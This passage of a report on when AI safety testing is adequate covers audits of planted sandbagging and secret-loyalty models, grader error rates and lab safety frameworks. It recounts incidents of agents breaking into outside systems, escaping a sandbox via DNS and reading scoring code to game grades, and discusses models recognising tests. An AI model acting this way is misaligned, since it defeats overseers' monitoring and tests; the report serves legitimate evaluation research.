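| Lamerton and Roger | fixed prompts, politician unknown | 0% of replies revealed the loyalty |
| Lamerton and Roger | fixed prompts, politician known | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

Concealment explains much of the spread. The auditors did best against saboteurs that didn't try to hide. The main models showed the secret loyalty in about 70% of the conversations that met the hidden condition, but the auditors' prompts didn't produce those conversations. Even telling the auditors the condition didn't help when they didn't know the politician.

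Several of these results are limited by small samples. If auditors find three out of three planted failures, their true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Similarly, each rate in Lamerton and Roger's study comes from 30 replies, so any single rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%.

The studies also define success differently. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the auditors flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. AuditBench contains no harmless models, so its success rates don't account for false alarms, and an agent allowed ten guesses has little reason to withhold a doubtful one. Kaur's measure of discrimination also requires a false-alarm rate.

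More access to a model did not always help. In AuditBench, tools that read or alter a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on models with stronger training against confession. The best tool used a second model to write varied prompts and needed no access to internals. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability of every sandbagging model. However, this training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a training method that brings out hidden behaviours without the auditor knowing what triggers them, but the method has yet to be compared with other audit methods.

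An audit can also go wrong if the auditor detects signs that a failure was planted rather than the failure itself. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) guards against this. Its auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only send inputs to the models and read their predictions. Before the audits, the researchers checked that each flawed model returned predictions in exactly the same form as its clean version. Afterwards, they read every call in which the auditor's code had tried to inspect the model or the tool directly.

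### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

An audit of planted failures is useful only if natural failures are about as hard to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters. They trained each of 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the quirk appeared about equally often within each group.

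The success of four interpretability methods depended strongly on how the researchers had planted a quirk in the model. Adding the quirk during the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise, often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards. Passing it from one model to another through example conversations generally made it much harder still. In AuditBench, the agent's success rate also varied with the training methods. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest combination of methods and 22.2% on the hardest.

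These results suggest that audits of planted failures are too optimistic, but planting a failure can also make an audit harder than it should be. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had released and found that training had damaged many of them. One model, trained to answer only yes or no, gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. This made its auditors do worse, though the model was not hiding anything. In another set of models, one interpretability tool worked better the more a model's general abilities resembled those of the original model. Since planting can make an audit either too easy or too hard, an evaluator can't correct for the bias with a fixed margin.

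Wang and colleagues propose checking, before anyone uses such a model, that it misbehaves when triggered and only then, that it keeps its general abilities, and that its text and activations look like those of the original. *Fault-Based Testing* sets a similar requirement for mutants, which are useful only if they behave differently from the original program on a small share of the tests.

These checks make a planted failure more plausible, but only a comparison with natural failures could show that it is realistic. Andrews and colleagues could make that comparison because they had 38 real faults, but AI researchers have far fewer. Anthropic reports that its red-teaming agent also found unplanted behaviours that are described in the Claude 4 system card. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many other unplanted behaviours the agent missed.

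### A real failure as a check

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached the answers to a test. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, asked whether alignment testing could have foreseen this. Following OpenAI's own account, they divided the incident into four behaviours:

- writing files to shared systems without permission;
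- asking other agents for help;
- sharing solutions and security weaknesses with other agents;
- using those weaknesses to reach outside systems.

Slocum and colleagues report that standard alignment tests do not measure most of these behaviours, and that the AI safety community had not flagged them as especially concerning. Such tests usually check for one kind of misconduct in a single run, whereas the incident combined several kinds, some of them not serious on their own, over thousands of runs.

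This is a hard case for the coupling effect. A test for the smaller behaviours might well have given warning of the larger one, as the hypothesis predicts for program faults. But nobody would have run that test unless they already saw agents asking one another for help as a problem.

The researchers then tried to reproduce the behaviours in publicly available models, first in environments they built by hand and then with an automated method. For the latter, an auditing model received a general description of each behaviour and invented scenarios to provoke it, a second model carried out the tasks, and a third judged the result. The automated method produced all four behaviours, but asking other agents for help was the rarest and accounted for most of the cost.

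If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the behaviour, an evaluator needs about 160 attempts for an 80% chance of seeing it. Slocum and colleagues reduced the computation needed to find the rarest behaviour by a factor of 2.2 by having another model review each round of attempts and suggest ideas for the next. At a 1% success rate, that would be like needing about 73 attempts instead of 160.

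The reproduction shows that an automated audit can find these behaviours once someone has described them, but not that it would have found them before the incident. The researchers leave open how to anticipate them. The hand-built environments were also simpler than the real one and used simulated agents. Adding one line to the prompt telling the model that it had been trained to collaborate greatly increased requests for help. An outside tester who didn't know how OpenAI had trained its agents could therefore have badly underestimated the rate.

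Grading also caused problems in the hand-built test for requests for help. Some agents found the scoring code, concluded that asking for help, the misconduct under test, would raise their score, and changed their behaviour accordingly. The researchers excluded those runs from the results.

### Adequacy belongs to the tests and the grader together

The definition of an adequacy criterion, C(P, S, T), includes a program, a specification and a test set, but no grader. Staats and colleagues define a "complete adequacy criterion" that also includes the grader, and accepts or rejects the tests and the grader as a pair.

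They show why this matters with a program that should output the previous input, or 0 at the first step. In simplified form:

```
1  stored := 0
2  repeat:
3      output stored
4      stored := input × 2
```

Line 4 should not double the input. Inputs range from –49 to 50, and a tester can choose between two test sets. One contains all 100 possible one-step tests, and the other contains one two-step test chosen at random. The table gives the chance of detecting the fault.

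| Test set | Grader checks only the output | Grader also checks `stored` |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 one-step tests | 0% | 100% |
| One random two-step test | 99% | 99.99% |

A grader that checks only outputs can't detect the fault in any one-step test, because the wrong value doesn't reach the output until the second step. The single two-step test is therefore far better than the 100 one-step tests with this grader, but slightly worse with the other one. Anyone who claims that one test set or criterion detects more than another therefore has to specify the grader.

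The office agent has the same problem. If it uploads a customer list and then writes that it has sent nothing, a grader that reads only the final reply will pass the run, even though the scenario provoked the leak. The grader can detect the leak if it reads the log of actions.

Showing a model grader more of a run can make it less accurate, because it can lose track of long logs. Model graders are therefore an exception to Staats and colleagues' claim that a grader that observes more is always at least as good, provided it raises no false alarms. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three models' judgments with human labels on 200 runs of coding agents. The models agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment, but struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action.

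### What a missed failure costs

Suppose the tests provoke ten leaks and the grader misses 30% of leaks. It would catch seven on average. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all ten is about six in a million, so the company would almost certainly still learn that its agent leaks.

The grader's misses are probably not independent, though. If all ten leaks are of one kind, such as customer data in a friendly progress update, the grader may miss every one. If it always misses the kinds that make up 30% of leaks and always catches the rest, the expected number of detections among ten leaks of one kind is still seven, but there is a 30% chance of detecting none.

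A grader's misses matter more when failures are rare. If the tests provoke only one leak, a grader that misses 30% of leaks leaves a 30% chance of a clean result. Ruling out a leak rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 clean runs with a perfect grader and 427 with this one. An evaluator who reports 299 clean runs without the grader's miss rate overstates the evidence.

### How often model graders are wrong

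Recent checks of graders against human labels found very different error rates. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four graders on 596 model replies. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked Claude Sonnet 3.5 as a grader of agents that remember earlier tasks.

| Grader | Unsafe replies missed | Flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier built for the task | 3% | 17% |
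| Phi-3.5-mini | 35% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, on agents with memory | 1% | 39% |

The three graders in the middle are small general-purpose models, so their results don't show how well leading models would do. But a weak grader can clearly ruin a good test set. With the worst of the three, ruling out a failure rate of 1% would take about 5,000 clean runs. A program that searches for telltale phrases can do just as badly. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one such program labelled under 1% of replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same replies and agreed closely with a human. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

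Different graders err in different directions. Three of the four graders in *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests respect for human rights, missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies. In contrast, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-checked samples and found that standard graders greatly overestimate how often attacks succeed. A false alarm takes a person's time to check, but a missed failure is worse for a safety claim because nobody rereads a run that passed.

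A grader's accuracy also depends on the kind of failure. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), two model graders agreed closely on abusive and discriminatory content (kappa above 0.88), but less closely on sycophancy (0.61) and on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (0.69). Whenever two graders disagree, at least one is wrong. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found models better at recognising violence than unsafe financial advice. A single average error rate can therefore hide a grader's weakness on the failure that the safety claim is about.

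A grader's errors can distort a comparison between models even when the same grader scores all of them. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that an earlier grader, GPT-4.1, flagged one harmful behaviour about twice as often as it should have, and that the excess differed between the groups of models being compared. Such uneven errors can make one training method look safer than another when the two are equally safe.

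### A proposed axiom: detection

None of Weyuker's axioms requires that testing be able to reveal a failure, so this report proposes a *detection* axiom. It builds on Staats and colleagues' restatement of mutation adequacy, in which the grader must signal a fault in every mutant on at least one test.

Let F be a list of planted failures, P_f a copy of the system P with failure f, and G the grader. The pair (T, G) is adequate for P and S only if, for every f in F, G has at least a stated chance, say 95%, of correctly flagging a failure when T is run on P_f. G's false alarm rate per run on harmless behaviour must also stay below a stated limit. Otherwise a grader that flagged every run would satisfy the axiom. The limit applies to each run and not to the whole test set, because extra tests raise the chance of at least one false alarm, so a limit on the whole set would violate monotonicity.

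If the grader G never recognises failure f, no test set is adequate with G, however many tests it contains. The applicability axiom should therefore require an adequate pair of test set and grader for every system, not an adequate test set for every grader. The company then knows it has to replace the grader, which it would not learn from a rule about tests alone.

Equivalent mutants are less of a problem here than in ordinary software. A software tester often can't tell whether a surviving mutant is equivalent, but someone who plants a failure in a model knows how to trigger it and can demonstrate it. Taylor and colleagues required such a demonstration for their sandbagging models, which had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a secret password. A planted failure that nobody can demonstrate within the scope of the safety claim should not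 be on the list.

The remaining obstacle is the number of runs required. The table shows how many runs give a 95% chance of at least one correct flag, assuming that the grader's misses are independent.

| Runs in which the planted failure occurs | Perfect grader | Misses 30% | Misses 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | 29,956 |

A company can calculate these numbers before testing, so the weaker form of applicability suggested earlier holds. It can also compare the cost of a better grader with that of more runs. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, replacing a grader that misses 90% of those failures with one that misses 30% saves about 2,570 runs.

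Testers who know the list of planted failures can cheat the axiom by writing one test for each. Someone else should therefore plant the failures and reveal them only after the company has finalized its tests and its grader. If the testing catches all 29 of 29 different failures, the company can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 90% of failures drawn from the same source. Ideally the 29 would come from several training methods, since Szablewski and colleagues found that the method matters so much.

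"The same source" is the weak point, because a list written before July 2026 would probably not have included agents asking one another for help. The company can add each new failure to F, including those from other companies' incidents, and replant the whole list whenever it changes the model. The list will still omit failures that nobody has seen yet, so detecting the planted failures can be necessary for adequacy but not sufficient.

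## How existing evaluation frameworks measure up

Several AI companies, the European Union and government institutes have published frameworks for testing AI models. Their rules about testing are of three kinds, shown here for the office agent:

- An adequacy criterion sets how much testing is enough: "Test 299 scenarios drawn at random from real tasks."
- A verdict threshold sets which results are acceptable: "Do not release the agent if it leaks in more than 1% of runs."
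- A duty to test requires some testing: "Test the agent before release."

Only an adequacy criterion defines when a developer can stop testing. The existing frameworks mostly set verdict thresholds and require testing, and they let the developer decide whether it has tested enough.

### Who decides that the testing was enough

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect in July. It lists capabilities that call for stronger precautions, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For each capability, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. Anthropic's experts write up their assessment in a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether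 the risk assessment is adequate.

Under this policy, two people therefore decide what is adequate. Two others could decide differently about the same model, safety claim and tests, so the policy doesn't define a function C(P, S, T). Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is. It also recommends the "strong argument" standard for the whole industry, but does not commit to following it unilaterally.

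OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity, OpenAI does not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. "Critical" capability requires such safeguards during development too. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company runs automated evaluations, and experts carry out "deep dives" to check that these measure the right things. An internal Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, stronger protections or further evaluation, and the company's leaders make the final decision. When the group asks for further evaluation, it is in effect judging the testing inadequate, but it makes that judgment case by case.

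OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers three stages: research, use inside the company, and release. 日本時事新聞's news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the testing it requires. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Before staff use a model for everyday work, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays logs of real coding work. Outside organisations test the most capable models before release.

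The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was published in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to write their own safety framework, run state-of-the-art evaluations, and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable by their own criteria. They also agree to bring out a model's full abilities in testing and to reduce the chance that it deceives its evaluators. Each company therefore decides for itself how much testing is enough.

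OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to the Code and a similar Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause over 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. Testers can't count such incidents in a test run, so they need claims about smaller behaviours, such as whether a model disables its monitoring, but the definition doesn't include any.

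In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning evaluations. Each evaluation has an alert threshold meant to flag a model before it reaches the critical level. This builds in a safety margin, but the threshold is still for judging the model, not for judging whether the evaluation is adequate.

Government guidance is more general. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends testing at several checkpoints, including after fine-tuning and after release. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework calls on organisations to document their test sets and demonstrate performance in conditions similar to real use, but lets them set their own risk tolerance.

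| Framework | Closest thing to a stopping rule | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Two executives find the risk assessment adequate | Verdict thresholds, with adequacy left to judgement |
| OpenAI's framework | The advisory group asks for no further evaluation and leaders agree | Verdict thresholds, with adequacy left to judgement |
| EU Code | The developer judges the risks acceptable | Duty to test, with a threshold the developer sets |
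| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Results stay below the alert threshold | Verdict threshold |
| UK and US guidance | The developer has tested at the recommended stages | Duty to test |

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, finds that company policies commonly cover when and how often to test, and say the company intends to bring out a model's full capabilities. Neither of these elements determines how many tests are enough.

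### Precise thresholds still need enough evidence

A single success can prove that a model has a capability, so further tests can change an evaluation's verdict. OpenAI first announced that its model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company concluded after further evaluations that the model did reach it. The extra tests changed the verdict without making the testing less adequate, so the case is consistent with monotonicity.

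A conclusion that a model lacks a capability depends on how hard the testers tried to find it. Suppose a model can solve a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. One attempt will probably fail, but if testers run 50 independent attempts and keep the best, they have a 92% chance of seeing a success. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not used this basic technique in some of its evaluations. An adequacy criterion for capability tests therefore has to specify the testing effort, such as the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed.

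Anthropic's policy sets an unusually exact threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling of the pace of progress also meets it, if automation plausibly explains a large part of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, if normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, double the pace would multiply it by 81.

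Even this definition didn't prevent disagreement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2 in its August Risk Report. METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

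The policy sets a precise threshold but no standard for how precise the estimate has to be. If the estimate of 1.97 had a margin of error of 0.2, Anthropic could be on either side of the threshold of 2, whereas a margin of 0.02 would place it below. An adequacy criterion could require the whole range to be below 2 before the company treats the threshold as uncrossed. Until then, the company would either collect more data or take the precautions anyway.

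On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. As Zinner points out, both can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's progress. But the public can't check the claim in the filing, because Anthropic has not released all the forecasts behind it.

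### A small criterion with numbers

An explicit criterion appears in a research paper. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure in small models, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Because benchmarks judged the results, the researchers needed rules for which benchmarks to accept. For each candidate, they inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses, and required that:

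- the labels on the inspected examples were correct;
- the benchmark differed from the others for the same failure in its subject, source, scoring or form of interaction;
- the responses showed the failure itself, not a misunderstanding of the test;
- the benchmark, or a faithful sample of it, ran within about 30 minutes.

They also used benchmark results to choose a model for each failure. The untrained model had to score between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark, where 1 is perfect, so that it had room to improve and its poor results didn't simply reflect a lack of ability. Each benchmark also needed at least 25 independently graded samples. When many rows were generated from one scenario template, only the underlying scenarios counted toward this minimum.

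Anyone can check these rules, and several are sensible. Counting scenarios instead of rows stops testers from padding a benchmark with near-duplicates. The upper limit of 0.9 ensures that the benchmark has already exposed the failure in a real model. Experimental evidence also supports the rule about variety. Chen and colleagues found that improving a model on only one benchmark did not improve its results on other tests.

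But the samples are small. If all 25 inspected labels are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Likewise, 25 clean runs would only rule out a failure rate above 11%. That many runs may be enough to detect a large improvement in a model that often misbehaves, but far too few to establish that a failure is rare.

The rules are also not monotonic. Suppose a benchmark takes 25 minutes to run and the untrained model scores 0.88. Adding easy examples could push the score above 0.9 or the running time above 30 minutes, and the benchmark would no longer qualify, even though it still contains every original test. The score limit makes sense for research that needs room for improvement, but a safety standard should not include one, because it would reject a test set on which a safe model did well.

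A separate check was meant to ensure that the new training hadn't damaged a model's general abilities. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on some ability test lay entirely below the original model's. The fewer questions a test has, the easier this check is to pass. The table shows roughly how large a drop can go unnoticed for a model that scores about 70%.

| Questions per model | Largest drop that passes |
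|---|---|
| 50 | 25 points |
| 200 | 13 points |
| 800 | 6 points |

Chen and colleagues used 200 or 300 questions per test and acknowledge that their check could rule out a collapse in abilities but could not show that abilities were unchanged. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but every method still passed. If a rule set the smallest drop the check must be able to detect, developers could not pass by asking too few questions.

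### The frameworks against seven properties

The table applies the properties from the earlier sections to three sets of rules. OpenAI's column combines its framework with its November document. To compare policy with practice, the last column covers how Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, a recent model. "Not stated" means the rules don't specify either way.

| Property | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's framework | Benchmark rules | Mythos 5.1 in practice |
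|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability within a budget | not stated | not stated | met | partly met |
| Monotonicity | not stated | not stated | not met | not stated |
| Internals affect which tests are needed | partly met | not stated | not met | partly met |
| Retesting after changes | partly met | partly met | met | met |
| Whole-system testing | partly met | met | partly met | partly met |
| Independence from signs of testing | partly met | partly met | not stated | partly met |
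| Detection of known failures | partly met | partly met | partly met | partly met |

**Budget and monotonicity.** Applicability can't be checked for either company's policy because neither sets a failure rate to rule out or a number of runs. The benchmark rules satisfy applicability because they include a time limit and allow a smaller sample. Monotonicity is also an open question when people decide adequacy case by case. An expert who learns of an embarrassing result may lose confidence in tests that previously seemed sufficient. That can be reasonable if the result exposes a flaw in the tests, but not if it only shows that the model did badly.

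**Internals.** Anthropic plans to include interpretability in its alignment assessments once a model can dramatically speed up research. Its policy earns a partial mark because it requires evidence from inside the model but doesn't explain how that evidence changes which tests the model needs. OpenAI may also start using such evidence, since *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that four organisations, including the interpretability company Goodfire, will assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring.

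**Retesting.** Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. OpenAI reconsiders its model reports at least every six months, according to Blockport, and revises them when further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise its risk. The condition on integrations would cover a new tool for the office agent. But Kadadekar's compressed models refused fewer harmful requests without becoming more capable, so a trigger based on capability would not prompt a retest.

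OpenAI gets the higher mark for evaluating the whole system because its safety reviews cover the model and its safeguards together. In September 2026, an agent doing search tasks in training exploited a gap in the DNS settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and staff began checking three minutes later, but 2.5 hours passed before they stopped the job. Tests of the model alone would not have revealed the gap or the delay.

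The system under test also changes between stages. OpenAI's researchers have used 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, far more than most customers will use. Anthropic's Risk Reports discuss how models and precautions work together, but its policy does not require testing each combination, so the policy gets a partial mark.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework limits how many tests a model may recognise as tests, though both companies take the problem seriously. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly detect and manipulate testing, and requires outside reviewers who understand how evaluations can mislead. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance as a research topic and includes replays of real work in its tests.

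**Detection.** Anthropic has come closest to a measurable rule here, although the rule uses failures found by other people instead of planted ones. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal for the company's internal search for jailbreaks to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. The company compared the two on its safeguards against biological weapons and declared the goal complete in October 2026.

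The overlap between the two groups' findings can help estimate how many jailbreaks both missed, which the total number of findings doesn't show. Suppose the company finds 30, outsiders find 20, and 10 are the same. The company has found half of the outsiders' jailbreaks, which suggests that its 30 are half of a total of 60. Together the groups have found 40, so about 20 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate assumes that the groups search independently and that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find. If both find mainly the easy ones, the true number remaining is higher.

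OpenAI has its strongest models attack its containment, which tests one safeguard but not whether a grader would notice sabotage. It therefore gets a partial mark for a different reason than Anthropic does.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 in practice

The audit in the Mythos 5.1 system card included roughly 4,100 simulated sessions, enough to support a definite claim about how rare a given kind of misconduct is. If that misconduct had appeared in none of them, the rule of three would put its rate below about 0.07% with 95% confidence. But if the model recognised the test in 35% of sessions, as Anthropic reported, excluding those sessions leaves about 2,670 and raises the limit to about 0.11%. The limit could be higher still, because Anthropic's strict measure misses some recognition.

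The model gets partial marks for budget, internals and signs of testing. Anthropic published enough information to calculate what a clean result would establish. It also examined the model's internals for signs that it recognized tests, but a third of the sessions still provided doubtful evidence.

The audit is too small to rule out misconduct at the rates Anthropic later measured. The company's internal monitoring found the model working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If misconduct occurred in 0.01% of sessions, the audit's 4,100 sessions would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any. The comparison is rough, since a session contains many completions and the audit is designed to provoke misconduct. It still suggests using the audit to rule out fairly common misconduct before release and monitoring to measure rarer misconduct afterwards.

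Mythos 5.1 meets the retesting requirement because Anthropic publishes a new system card with every model release, including one for Mythos 5.2 in November. It partly meets the whole-system requirement because only a few audit sessions came from real internal work. The closest evidence on detection is the small audit by Treutlein and colleagues, in which the saboteurs didn't try to hide.

### The defence of loose wording

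Exact rules can become obsolete quickly. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months and a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that one round of evaluations had finished three days late because its teams were improving them. Following the rule strictly would have meant running worse tests to finish on time. The company extended the interval to six months. It also reported that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence, so it had no reliable way to meet that requirement.

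Experts can also respond to failures that a checklist omits. A committee that had seen agents asking one another for help before the Hugging Face incident could have requested more tests straight away, whereas those transcripts might have passed a fixed criterion. Developers can also optimize for published rules, as in Wang and Huang's model, so a vague standard may be harder to exploit.

The strongest defence is that safety does not depend on tests alone. A safety case, which the aviation and nuclear industries rely on, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for the office agent could combine a test result, a mail tool that blocks outside addresses, and a person who reviews unusual transfers. The company might then need fewer test runs than if testing were its only protection.

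Anthropic used this approach in its August Risk Report, which makes eight main claims about misaligned models. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Four claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of these models, and their alignment assessment. Individually, the four claims rate such misalignment only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

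Several pieces of moderate evidence can together support a strong conclusion if they are sufficiently independent. Suppose 10% of models are badly misaligned, and each of four checks clears 20% of those models and all the others. If the checks fail independently, a model that passes all four has only a 0.02% chance of being badly misaligned. If all four miss the same models, the chance is 2.2%, more than a hundred times higher.

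| Checks passed | Independent mistakes | Same mistakes every time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Two | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Four | 0.02% | 2.2% |

These figures are invented, but the risk of shared mistakes is real. A model that hides its misalignment in tests could mislead both researchers who study earlier models and those who assess the current one. A safety case should therefore include evidence that its supporting checks fail for different reasons. Evaluators can get some of this evidence by running all the checks on the same models with planted failures and seeing which failures each check misses.

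OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

### The case against it

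Loose wording lets a developer see the results before deciding what counts as enough. The people who decide may also want the release to go ahead. Anthropic has some protections against this. Its board and a separate trust see each Risk Report, and staff can report violations anonymously. An outside party reviews compliance about once a year, but the policy limits that review to procedure. A company could therefore comply fully after running too few tests, as long as the required people approved them.

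In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that its model had crossed a threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore wrote a report on sabotage risk, even though it did not believe the model had crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable precaution when the evidence is unclear, and a policy could require it in such cases.

Critics also worry about changes to the rules. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that the earlier policy clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and calls the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace. This argument is about what to do when a model is risky, and doesn't explain why a company can't decide in advance how much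 testing it needs to find out whether a model is risky.

Outside evaluators with more access can reduce the problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators based inside companies. But evaluators would still need a standard, because access doesn't settle every disagreement. METR read the unredacted section of Anthropic's report and still disagreed with the company about how to present its findings. Without a rule for how much testing is enough, an auditor who thinks there were too few tests can only offer one expert's opinion against another's.

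Many of the arguments for loose wording are about letting experts decide which failures to test for and how to weigh the evidence. Experts can keep that freedom and still write down, before testing begins, how much testing they will do. They can also revise the rule between models, with a public explanation, but not after seeing a result they dislike. Exact targets do encourage gaming, but publishing the number of runs doesn't reveal the test scenarios.

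For example, Anthropic's policy recommends a strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that substantially raises the chance of a global catastrophe. No test can measure that chance. But a company could attach a criterion to one supporting claim, that the model tries to disable its monitoring in less than 0.1% of its internal tasks:

1. Draw tasks at random from the model's real internal work.
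2. Run enough of them to include 3,000 that the model doesn't recognise as tests.
3. Before starting, show that the same tests and grader catch 29 of 29 planted saboteurs.

For a model that recognises 35% of tests, the second step takes about 4,600 runs, only slightly more than the 4,100 sessions in the Mythos 5.1 audit. Experts would still have to decide how much the claim contributes to the larger argument, but an outsider could check whether the company had tested the claim enough.
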